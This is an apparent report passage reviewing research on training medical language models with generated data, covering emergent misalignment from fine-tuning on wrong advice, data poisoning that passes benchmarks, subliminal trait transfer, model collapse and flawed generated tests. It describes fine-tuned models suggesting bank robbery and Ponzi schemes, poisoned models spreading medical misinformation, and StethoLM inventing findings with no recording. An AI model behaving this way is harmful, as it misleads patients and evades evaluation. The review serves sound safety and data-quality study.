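In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

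Bad medical advice has the same effect. For a 2025 OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and law. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Some of the obviously wrong answers were absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor.

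Models trained on wrong answers in any of the fields showed broad misconduct, while models trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. About a quarter of the 44 test prompts concerned health, so the test partly overlapped with the training subject of the model trained on bad health advice.

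To find out why this happens, the OpenAI team compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active in lines spoken by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then make it more likely to imitate characters who give such advice, and those characters would also give other harmful advice, such as to rob a bank.

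The team then mixed correct and wrong answers. Misconduct appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code the share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona pattern was already more active at 5%, when the tests still found no misconduct.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share of wrong answers in 6,000 examples for GPT-4o. They measured how well the models answered questions in the field they had been trained on, with a language model as judge. These are the shares of health answers judged dangerous:

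| Wrong answers in training | If the errors were obvious | If the errors were subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 78% |
| 75% | 52% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, even 10% to 25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but these counts include no dangerous answers at those levels. The share of answers rated excellent fell from 92% for the untuned model to between 42% and 48%. But it was about the same with 10% wrong answers as with 25%, so the fall may have come from fine-tuning itself, for example if the training answers were shorter than GPT-4o's own. The researchers didn't tune a model on only correct answers, which would have settled the question. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies AI training data and so benefits if developers worry about data quality.

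The two studies also suggest different thresholds for unrelated misconduct. Ouyang and colleagues' finance models showed it when 75% of their training answers were wrong, but not at 50%, while the OpenAI health models showed it at 25%. The studies used the same base model and number of examples but different subjects, so neither threshold necessarily applies to other datasets.

### Why ordinary errors may be different

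In all of these experiments, somebody deliberately asked a model for wrong answers, and the answers were one-sided as well as wrong. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' subtle examples, a person with a drooping eyelid is told that the cause is almost always muscle fatigue and that a doctor's visit can wait, although a drooping eyelid can be a sign of neurological disease. Thousands of answers like this one consistently play down danger.

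A generator meant to give correct answers makes other kinds of mistakes, such as writing 175 instead of 170 for the heart-rate threshold, or adding "coarse" to the description of crackles in one StethoLM pair. Some of these errors make the advice riskier and others make it more cautious. They can still teach the model a wrong threshold, but if the persona explanation is right, they should cause much less misconduct, because a malicious character is no more likely than an honest one to write 175.

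The OpenAI team also fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people. These models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Little research has covered the range between careful and malicious data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) points out that existing experiments class training data as either benign or malign.

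Accidental errors aren't always easy to tell from deliberate ones, because they can also lean in one direction, for example when a generator tends to reassure patients. A developer who finds errors in a sample should therefore record how many there are and whether they make the advice more or less cautious.

### A few planted falsehoods

Someone who wants to corrupt a model can do it with far less material. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced as little as 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical claims but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

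That percentage is for text used in a model's original training, not for fine-tuning pairs, so it doesn't apply directly to them. It is so low partly because the misinformation was concentrated on a few subjects. Errors in a set of pairs can be concentrated in the same way by accident. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 pairs concern metformin and kidney function, and 150 of those come from the old label. The 150 wrong pairs make up only 0.15% of the dataset but 75% of its pairs on that subject. A random sample of 300 pairs would probably include none of them.

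Multiple-choice benchmarks also failed to detect much larger amounts of bad data. For *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mixtures of bad medical advice and harmless chat. On the exam-style medical tests, every version scored within one point of the original model. When a judge model scored free-text answers to medical questions, the best and worst versions differed by more than 50 points out of 100.

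### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A checker can only remove errors that are visible in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a generator can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The share of the copy's answers that named the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 12% to 60%. Misconduct also passed from one model to another through numbers, even after the team had filtered out those with sinister associations.

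The effect largely disappeared when the generator and the trained model came from different base models. A little mathematics shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose that both models start from the same internal numbers θ₀ and that the generator's have since changed by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ from the original model's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in θ. If training minimizes the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one small step changes the new model by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the generator's own is

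Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the new model away from the generator, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different numbers, they have different J matrices and the argument fails.

Most of the medical projects described so far don't meet this condition. Fully Open Meditron's generator, for example, came from a different family than the models trained on its pairs. Even the two sizes of Llama that Woo and colleagues used have different internal numbers. The condition holds when a developer trains a model on its own output, as the Self-Instruct team did with GPT-3. A developer who has given the generator an unusual prompt or extra training can avoid the risk by fine-tuning a model from another family.

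### Models that always answer

A dataset can also be one-sided because every question in it has an answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained StethoLM on their generated pairs about heart and lung recordings, starting from MedGemma, a medical model from Google. When asked about a recording without being given one, MedGemma declined to answer, but StethoLM described sounds and suggested diagnoses.

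A judge model marked 28.5% of these answers correct, compared with 47.8% when the model had the recording. With a recording from a different patient, the figure was 31.9%. Some questions contain part of the answer, such as one about the reasoning behind a diagnosis of asthma. For others, the model can guess a common finding. A correct guess is no safer for a patient than a wrong one, because either way a clinician whose stethoscope had failed would have no sign of the failure.

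The paper attributes the lost refusals to a broader problem with adapting language models to sound or images, so the pairs may not be the only cause. It also says both that the model "continues generating" answers and that it "occasionally" produces them, and it gives no refusal rate. Still, each pair matched a recording with an answer, so the training included no examples of refusal.

The obvious remedy is to include questions the source can't answer, as Woo and colleagues did for a third of their pairs. For StethoLM, the recording could be silent or missing, and the response could ask for a new one. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred refusals may not be enough if many of the other answers contain facts the model doesn't know.

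### What cleaning achieves

People usually delete bad pairs. Epifano compared deleting them with correcting their answers. The starting mixture contained 6,849 pairs of deliberately bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. The last column shows how many of the model's coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

| Treatment of the bad pairs | Training set still bad | Misaligned answers |
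|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 38% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting bad pairs worked much better than deleting them, and dilution doesn't fully explain the difference. The model misbehaved more after half the bad pairs were deleted than after a quarter were corrected, even though deletion left a smaller share of bad pairs. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them didn't help. Deleting a quarter of the bad pairs and adding correct answers to new medical questions brought the rate of misbehavior down to 23.1%, so some of the benefit came from having more good medical data of any kind. Correction also worked better than deletion for a Gemma model and for bad financial advice.

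Training on correct answers can also repair a damaged model. Brief further training on 1,712 corrected pairs cut misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%, while training on the same amount of ordinary chat cut them to 14.9%. The model's medical answers still scored about 10 points lower in quality than the original model's. Epifano notes that such repairs can hide misaligned behavior that returns when a prompt resembles the bad training data, but did not test for this.

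Shi and colleagues used real answers rather than deliberately bad ones. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite 45,000 doctors' replies to patients from the HealthCareMagic collection to make them safer. Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites in three rounds. They pooled the other 20,000 rewrites with 5,000 original replies that the model had scored as high-risk.

The team gave each pair in this pool a weight, adjusted the weights so that training on the weighted pairs would also fit the clinician-reviewed set, and kept the 80% with the highest weights. Llama 3.1 8B trained on this selection gave safe answers to 69.3% of 466 patient questions, compared with 62.9% for a random 80% and 57.3% for the whole pool. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 85.6%, 81.8% and 79.8%. A random 80% should contain about the same share of risky replies as the whole pool, so the 5.6-point gap between them for Llama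 suggests that differences of several points can arise by chance. The selection beat the best rival method by less, 4.6 points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen3.

Changing the mixture of training data mattered more. The team combined the reviewed and selected pairs into a safety set, then varied how often training drew from it instead of from 50,000 unscreened replies. The health scores are from HealthBench.

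| Share drawn from the safety set | Llama: safe answers | Llama: health score | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 | 78.5% | 34.2 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 | 86.3% | 33.0 |

Safety rose by 37 points for Llama and 17 for Qwen between the first and last rows, while health scores barely changed. But the rewriting instructions came from the same five risk categories as the safety test, so the models were trained in the kind of caution that scores well on the test. The paper's results also don't include the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the best mixture made them safer or only limited the damage from fine-tuning.

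### Is a 5% or 20% error rate harmful?

None of these experiments measured how much harm a given rate of accidental errors does, which is what a developer most needs to know. The Self-Instruct model improved even though only 58% of a sample of its training outputs were correct. But its developers didn't train a second model on corrected outputs for comparison, and they weren't testing medical advice.

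Shi and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a 20% rate of bad pairs. Exactly a fifth of its pool consisted of high-risk replies that doctors had written in good faith. Llama gave safe answers 57.3% of the time when trained on the whole pool and 74.7% when trained on the full safety set, in which at most 11% of the pairs could be such replies. For Qwen, the figures were 79.8% and 86.3%. The safety set was also larger and mostly clinician-reviewed, so the risky replies may not explain the whole difference. A reply could also be scored as high-risk without stating a false fact.

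For false facts, the effect should depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that a share s of the training pairs on one question give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. If the model assigns probability q to the wrong answer, its average loss is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = s. With s at 5%, the right answer remains by far the most likely, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will be correct. But a 5% error rate can also mean that the generator is right about 19 questions out of 20 and wrong every time about the twentieth. Then s is 100% for that question, and the model learns the wrong answer.

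This calculation ignores what the model knew beforehand and anything it infers from related pairs. But generators tend to repeat their mistakes, so the second case is probably common. If so, repeated errors on one subject matter more than the overall error rate, and a reviewer who finds one wrong pair should check every other pair on that subject.

A developer could test this directly and fairly simply by training one model on the generator's original pairs and another on the same pairs after experts had corrected them, then having clinicians compare the models' free-text answers on the affected subjects. Teams that kept the original versions of their corrected pairs already have the data for this.

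## What happens when models train on model output again and again?

The experiments described so far trained a model on generated pairs once. If each model writes the training set for the next, small losses can add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this model collapse and described two stages. Early on, the models lose rare content. Later, their output varies very little and barely resembles the original data. The early stage may be the more dangerous one in medicine because the text still looks normal.

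### How rare content disappears

A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution to n real blood test results, draws n new values from the fitted curve, throws the real ones away, fits a new curve to the drawn values, and repeats. The usual fit estimates the variance, a measure of spread, as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

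E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₖ

After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵏ of the original. With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance across runs constant but doesn't prevent collapse. The average stays constant only because a few runs drift to very large variances. In a typical run, the variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches zero with this correction too.

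Rare findings disappear more abruptly. If 1 in 1,000 records mentions a finding, a sample of 1,000 new records has about a 37% chance of not mentioning it at all, since (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model that learns only from those records gives the finding a probability of zero, so it can't return in later rounds.

More common findings last longer. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. If a finding starts in c records, a small share of the total, the probability that it has vanished by round k is exp(−c gₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ).

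| Records with the finding at the start | Lost by round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never | 14% |

By this calculation, collapse should be slow in a large dataset, but it can be much faster in practice, partly because developers rarely sample from a model's unadjusted probabilities. They often set the temperature below 1, which makes the text more coherent by favoring likely words. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "fracture" a 10% chance at some point in a report and "no fracture" 90%. At a temperature of 0.7, the 10% becomes 4.2%. If each new model learns the reduced share and generates at the same temperature, the share falls to 1.1%, then 0.2%, then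 0.01%, and a larger sample doesn't slow the decline.

Unlike these simple models, a real language model usually starts each round from a version already trained on a large amount of other text, so its output may still include a finding that has disappeared from the training set.

### Keeping the old data

In the calculations above, new data replaces old data every time. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic because developers usually add generated text to the data they already have. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original stories and all the earlier output.

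They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to data. If the first model has an error of E, replacing the data gives an error of nE after n rounds. Accumulating it gives

E (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65E. The reason is that the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/i². The larger training set isn't enough to explain the difference. If a developer discards the real data but generates more and more text to match the size of the accumulated set, the error still grows without limit, though slowly.

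| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced each round, same size | 10 E | 100 E |
| Replaced each round, growing size | 2.9 E | 5.2 E |
| Real data kept, output added | 1.55 E | 1.63 E |

Shumailov and colleagues also found that their language model got only slightly worse when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

A limit on the average error doesn't fully protect rare content. If 1 in 1,000 real records mentions a finding and the models never write about it, adding four sets of model-written records, each as large as the real set, reduces the finding's share to 1 in 5,000. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved major features such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

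### Four generations of clinical text

He, Xiang and colleagues (January 2026) studied repeated training on medical text in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They fine-tuned a model on real records, had it write a synthetic set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that set alone. They did this for four generations. Because they started from a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data rather than from prolonged training.

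In an experiment with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and 216,307 chest X-ray reports, repeated training on model output shrank the vocabulary from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, 95% of the reports followed one narrow template, and a sample contained no mention of a mass, nodule or fracture.

The larger Qwen3-8B, trained on notes about glaucoma patients, changed differently. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, mostly through irrelevant words, while terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have thought the model was improving.

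The team also trained a separate model to write reports from X-ray images. Each generation received the same 9,781 real images but learned from the previous generation's reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the image showed serious disease, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

Two physicians then edited 100 model-written discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. The summaries clearly got worse over the generations, but even the first model's were poor.

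Some of the paper's figures conflict.

| Outcome in the image-to-report model | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Fell from 82% to 30% | Rose from 34.2% to 95.2% |
| Overall safety score | Fell by 55% | Fell by 70% |
| Images called normal at the start | 60% | 40.1% |
| Detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Fell from 83% to near zero | Remained stable |

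The two pneumothorax results may measure different things. The 30% seems to be the share of real cases that the model found, and the 95% the share of all images in which it reported a collapsed lung. But a model that reported a collapsed lung that often should have found far more than 30% of the real cases. According to the paper, the model also called 95.2% of images normal. These figures might conflict because a program counted the words "no pneumothorax" as a detection. The results for false reassurance and loss of variety are consistent throughout the paper, but the size of the other effects is uncertain.

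### Real data, more data and filtering

He and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-2, using 5,000 reports per generation except when testing larger sets. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A model choosing between ten equally likely words at each step has a perplexity of 10. The model trained on real reports scored about 5.4, judging from the increases the paper gives.

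| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports, generation 4 | Vocabulary, generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 211.5 | 62 words |
| Model output only, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 words |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 words |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 words |
| 50% real | 6.8 | Not stated |
| 75% real | 6.2 | Not stated |

Real data made by far the biggest difference. Even at 25%, it prevented most of the decline in the model's ability to predict real reports, but it didn't restore the variety of the model's writing. The starting vocabulary was 6,025 words according to the paper's text and 3,611 according to a figure caption, and every result in the last column is tiny compared with either number.

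The filter kept the generated reports that most resembled real ones and favored the most unusual real reports. This doubled the vocabulary but hardly changed the perplexity.

The paper concludes that adding more generated text made the decline worse, but the difference between 211.5 and 346.6 could easily be chance, because the 211.5 has a standard deviation of 209. Still, the extra text clearly didn't help much. The team generated these reports at a temperature of 0.7, which would remove rare words from a large sample as well as a small one.

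The researchers suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may need to be real. They acknowledge that this threshold may differ in other settings, and it would be unwise to apply a figure from GPT-2 to a modern model.

### Does this apply to question-and-answer pairs?

The experiment was much harsher than what most developers do. Each generation discarded all the earlier data, nobody corrected the text before training, and most of the text models were tiny by current standards. Qwen3-8B was larger, but was trained on only 800 notes. In the radiology experiment, GPT-2 had no source document and generated reports from only a start marker and the heading "Findings:".

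Fully Open Meditron, by contrast, involved a single round of training on model output. It kept the existing public questions and did not use the trained models to write another corpus.

Giving the model real patient data in every round doesn't prevent the decline, however. The image-to-report model got worse even though it always had the real X-rays. He and colleagues also had a model write discharge instructions from patients' real diagnoses and medication lists, and practical advice still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words.

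*Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) is the closest test on medical question-answer pairs. It used PubMedQA and two small Qwen models. In each round, the model learned from the previous model's answers, while the questions and abstracts stayed the same. For comparison, other models trained repeatedly on the original human-written answers. The table shows the change after three rounds in the share of the answers' disease and chemical names that also appeared in the abstract.

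| Model | Trained on the previous model's answers | Trained on human-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | −16.5 points | +5.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | −24.1 points | +8.6 points |

The larger model's answers also grew from 42 words to 60. A name counted as supported only if the abstract had exactly the same wording, so some of the unsupported names may have been harmless synonyms. The study ran each experiment only twice and didn't measure how many answers were medically wrong. Still, the results moved in the same direction for both models in both runs.

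A likely reason is that a model learns from the pairs how closely to follow a source. If an answer mentions a drug that isn't in the abstract, the next model learns that answers can include such additions and may add more of its own.

### Rewriting from a fixed guideline

A developer who writes every new set of pairs from the same guideline with the same generator avoids this loop, because no set depends on the earlier ones. Suppose that each rewriting keeps 90% of a guideline's exceptions. If the developer writes each version from the one before, and the losses are independent, about 35% of the exceptions remain after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰). If the developer returns to the guideline each time, the tenth version still has 90%, and an exception missing from one version can reappear in the next.

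Even one rewrite by a language model can lose many of the facts in a text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrite hospital notes, then used Gemini 2.5 to check a sample fact by fact. A Llama model's versions preserved 59% of the original facts, and a Mistral model's preserved 81%. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the figures were 31% and 72%. Rewriting the notes in short chunks raised Llama's figure to 79%, but it also produced more unsupported statements, because the model processed each chunk without the rest of the note.

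The researchers also had a model rewrite its own output for five rounds without retraining it. The notes gradually lost details needed for assigning diagnosis codes, but they didn't collapse. This suggests that retraining the generator on its own output causes much of the damage in the other experiments, although those also used different models and tasks.

Returning to the guideline doesn't correct the generator's recurring errors. If it always omits the same exception, all ten versions will lack it. And if the developer replaces the generator with a model trained on its pairs, the training loop resumes, even with the guideline still in the prompt.

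### What a checker can do over many rounds

A checker that removes wrong examples before each round of training can make models improve instead of decline, at least for a while. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this mathematically for linear regression. In this setup, the checker has its own estimate of the right answer and accepts a generated example if it is close enough to that estimate.

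In a single round, filtering reduces random error but pulls the model towards the checker's mistakes. The model improves if the first effect is larger. Over many rounds, the checker's estimate determines where the model ends up. Leaving out random error, and assuming that the model closes the same fraction of the gap each time, its estimate after k rounds is

θₖ = c + ρᵏ(θ₀ − c)

where θ₀ is the model's starting estimate, c is the checker's estimate, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

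For example, doctors must not give metformin to patients whose eGFR is below 30. Suppose the model starts with a threshold of 26, the checker's estimate is 33, and ρ is 0.8.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 32.2 | 2.2 |
| Limit | 33.0 | 3.0 |

Four rounds of training almost eliminate the error, but further rounds bring most of it back. A developer who measured progress with the same checker would see steady improvement throughout and need independent gold labels to know when to stop. A stricter checker gets the model to 33 sooner but doesn't change its final result. The model reaches the right answer only if the checker has no bias and the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

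Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a 135-million-parameter language model that summarized news articles. In each round they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that best matched summaries written by people. The model improved for several rounds and then leveled off, while a version trained without this filtering stayed near its starting score. The filter was unusually good because every article came with a human-written summary to compare against, and most developers of medical pairs don't have human-written answers like these.

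The newest result comes from Sheen and Zhou (2026), who assumed in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that a checker measures every error exactly. They proved that strict enough checking shrinks the starting error by a constant factor each round in full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's internal numbers. But when developers adjust only some of these numbers, as they often do to save computing, checking too strictly can make the model worse because it leaves too few examples to learn from.

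They also found that some randomness in generation helps. If a generator gives nearly the same wrong answer every time, the checker has no better answers to choose from. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also uses randomness. It identifies the skills at which a model fails, then generates new pairs for those skills, adding noise so that the pairs aren't limited to the most likely content.

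These proofs concern linear regression, which has one true set of numbers to find. Medical writing has no single target. A checker can also narrow the data by rejecting unusual but correct cases. In a test on handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues suspected that their checker rejected correct examples of digits that were harder to generate.

### Marking generated text in medical records

A developer must know which data is real to keep it in the mixture, and this is becoming harder in medicine. A survey cited by He and colleagues found that 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to start soon. A developer who writes pairs from recent hospital notes may therefore be using passages that a model partly wrote.

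He and colleagues call for labeling AI-generated content in medical records, recording how it enters training data, and requiring physicians to verify it. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes that record systems automatically attach a tamper-evident mark to every entry written with AI help. Hospitals would also keep separate "Human Vaults" of physician-verified documents written without generative AI, to train and recalibrate later models. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) list watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in generated text) among the ways to filter such text out of training data.

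Shih concedes that harm to patients from this kind of loop is still theoretical, and that a mark shows where text came from, not whether it is correct. A yes-or-no mark would also not distinguish a draft that a doctor carefully rewrote from one signed unread, so the system would need to save the edits too. Marking is still worth doing now, because it is easy when a note is written and may be impossible years later.

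The vaults are harder to justify as a main source of training data. As more doctors use AI to draft notes, the records written without it will increasingly be old or come from hospitals that can't afford it. Shih warns that such records could entrench past biases. They would also contain outdated medical guidance, such as the old creatinine limits for metformin.

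## Can a model-written test measure a model?

Generated tests have a clear advantage over published exams because their questions are new, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Colelough and colleagues generated their textbook questions partly for this reason. But a test is useful only if better models score higher on it, which depends on the answer keys, the marking and the models' training data.

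### Wrong answer keys

Suppose every question in a test has two options and 10% of the answer keys are wrong. A model gets the mark if it and the key are both right or both wrong. If a model is truly right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the key, it scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. For a model with accuracy a and a key with error rate e, the score is

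a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The better model still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from five points to four, and both scores now vary more by chance. The expected gap would reach statistical significance with about 210 questions if the answer key were perfect, but it takes about 640 with this key.

The order can reverse if a model has learned the generator's mistakes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a third model on pairs from the generator that wrote the test. The model correctly answers 90% of the questions whose answer key is right, but gives the generator's wrong answer to 80% of the others.

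| Model | True accuracy | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, unrelated to the generator | 95% | 86% |
| Weaker model, unrelated to the generator | 90% | 82% |
| Model trained on the generator's pairs | 83% | 89% |

When some answers in the key are wrong, the least accurate model can get the highest score. A model's score exceeds its true accuracy by e(2r − 1), where e is the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key and r is the share of those questions on which the model chooses that wrong answer. The test therefore overrates any model that repeats more than half of the generator's mistakes.

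### Training and test pairs from the same process

Wang and colleagues used the same process to write the training and test pairs for StethoLM. With GPT-5 as the judge, StethoLM scored 47.8%, twice the 23.9% of the best competing model, a general audio model without this training.

StethoLM scored 28.5% without any recordings, which was more than any competing model scored with them. That part of its score can't come from analyzing the sounds better. The model may have learned how the generator words its answers, or which diagnoses are common in these collections.

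One of the paper's examples fits the first explanation. The question asks for three possible causes of a cough, and StethoLM lists an upper respiratory infection, acute bronchitis and an irritant cough, the same three as the reference answer and in the same order. A rival model's answer of asthma, acid reflux and postnasal drip might have been just as reasonable but would have been marked wrong. When the team judged StethoLM's lists of possible diagnoses by plausibility instead of agreement with the reference, its score on that task rose from 30.6% to 35.5%. They did not report how much the same change would have raised the rivals' scores.

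The team also tested the models on four collections of recordings that had supplied no training data. StethoLM scored 25.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model from Alibaba, scored 21.1%. StethoLM's lead was 4.1 points, down from 26.6 on the collections that had supplied training data, even though the same process had generated the test pairs for both. If StethoLM had gained only by imitating the generator's style, its lead should have shrunk less. It probably also learned things specific to the training collections, which could be real differences in sound or just which diagnoses to expect.

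### Do generated tests put models in the right order?

The most direct check is to give the same models a generated test and a human-written one and compare the rankings. The rankings disagreed in a small example from electrocardiography, where Ahrens and colleagues' fine-tuned models beat their base models on generated questions but not on questions a cardiologist wrote.

Agreement between two tests also depends on which models take them. Almost any test will rank a model with 1 billion parameters below one with 70 billion. On Colelough and colleagues' generated questions, hallucination rates fell from 27.1% at 1 billion parameters to 9.3% at 70 billion. The team's second experiment, in which clinicians ranked models' answers, shows that models of similar strength are much harder to rank.

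For that experiment, Colelough and colleagues chose eight models that had scored well on their generated test, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral Large. The clinicians saw a reference answer and the eight models' answers, in random order and without names, and produced more than 2,600 rankings.

Two clinicians who ranked the same answers barely agreed on the order, and the paper reports no statistically significant preference for any model. This is likely because all eight models had done well on the same test, so the clinicians had to rank many answers that were about equally good.

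Random disagreement on single questions can average out over many questions. The five most active clinicians' overall rankings each correlated above 0.82 with the combined ranking, but the combined ranking includes their own judgments, which raises the correlation.

The clinicians also labeled the quality of each answer, and models that hallucinated less tended to get better labels. The correlation was −0.71, with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This is mildly encouraging, but both measures came from the same generated questions, so the result can't show that a human-written test would rank the models the same way.

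### How generated exam questions work for students

Medical schools have long measured the quality of their exam questions. A question's difficulty is the share of students who answer it correctly. Its discrimination is the share of the best students who answer it correctly minus the share of the weakest students who do. Zouakia and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of model-written teaching material, of which 10 measured difficulty and 11 measured discrimination.

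The generated questions were often acceptable for classroom use. They were easier than teachers' questions in some studies and much harder in another. They usually separated stronger students from weaker ones acceptably well, but in four studies they did this less well than teachers' questions. In five studies, people had trouble telling which material a model had written, so a natural style is not a sign of a good question.

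Four studies found many wrong options that hardly any student chose. A four-option question with two implausible options works like a two-option question, which helps weak models most. Suppose one model knows 60% of the answers, another knows 80%, and both guess the rest. With four plausible options, they score 70% and 85%. With only two plausible options, they score 80% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.

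Students could also answer some questions without using the patient story. These questions test recall, which is often easy for a language model, so a question's difficulty for students may not predict its difficulty for models.

A developer can use discrimination to help find wrong keys, with models in place of students. If a two-option question has a wrong key, models with 95% accuracy will be marked correct about 5% of the time and models with 60% accuracy about 40% of the time. A question therefore needs checking if strong models are marked correct on it less often than weak ones. This doesn't work if the strong models make the same mistake as the generator.

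### What happens when the judge changes

Free-text answers need a grader as well as an answer key. Wang and colleagues had three judge models score StethoLM's answers to 200 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | GPT-5-mini | Qwen-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 69.5% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Detecting particular sounds | 46.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| Explaining a diagnosis | 45.0% | 51.0% | 64.5% |
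| Interpreting sounds by location | 41.5% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| Comparing two recordings | 39.5% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Writing a report | 32.0% | 34.0% | 56.5% |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 29.0% | 35.0% | 53.0% |

Switching the judge from GPT-5-mini to Gemini raised the score for writing reports by 24.5 points. The order of the tasks stayed broadly similar (rank correlation 0.64), but detecting sounds fell from second place to fifth. Rewording the judge's instructions changed scores by at most 5.5 points. Instructions meant to be lenient lowered the scores on six of the seven tasks.

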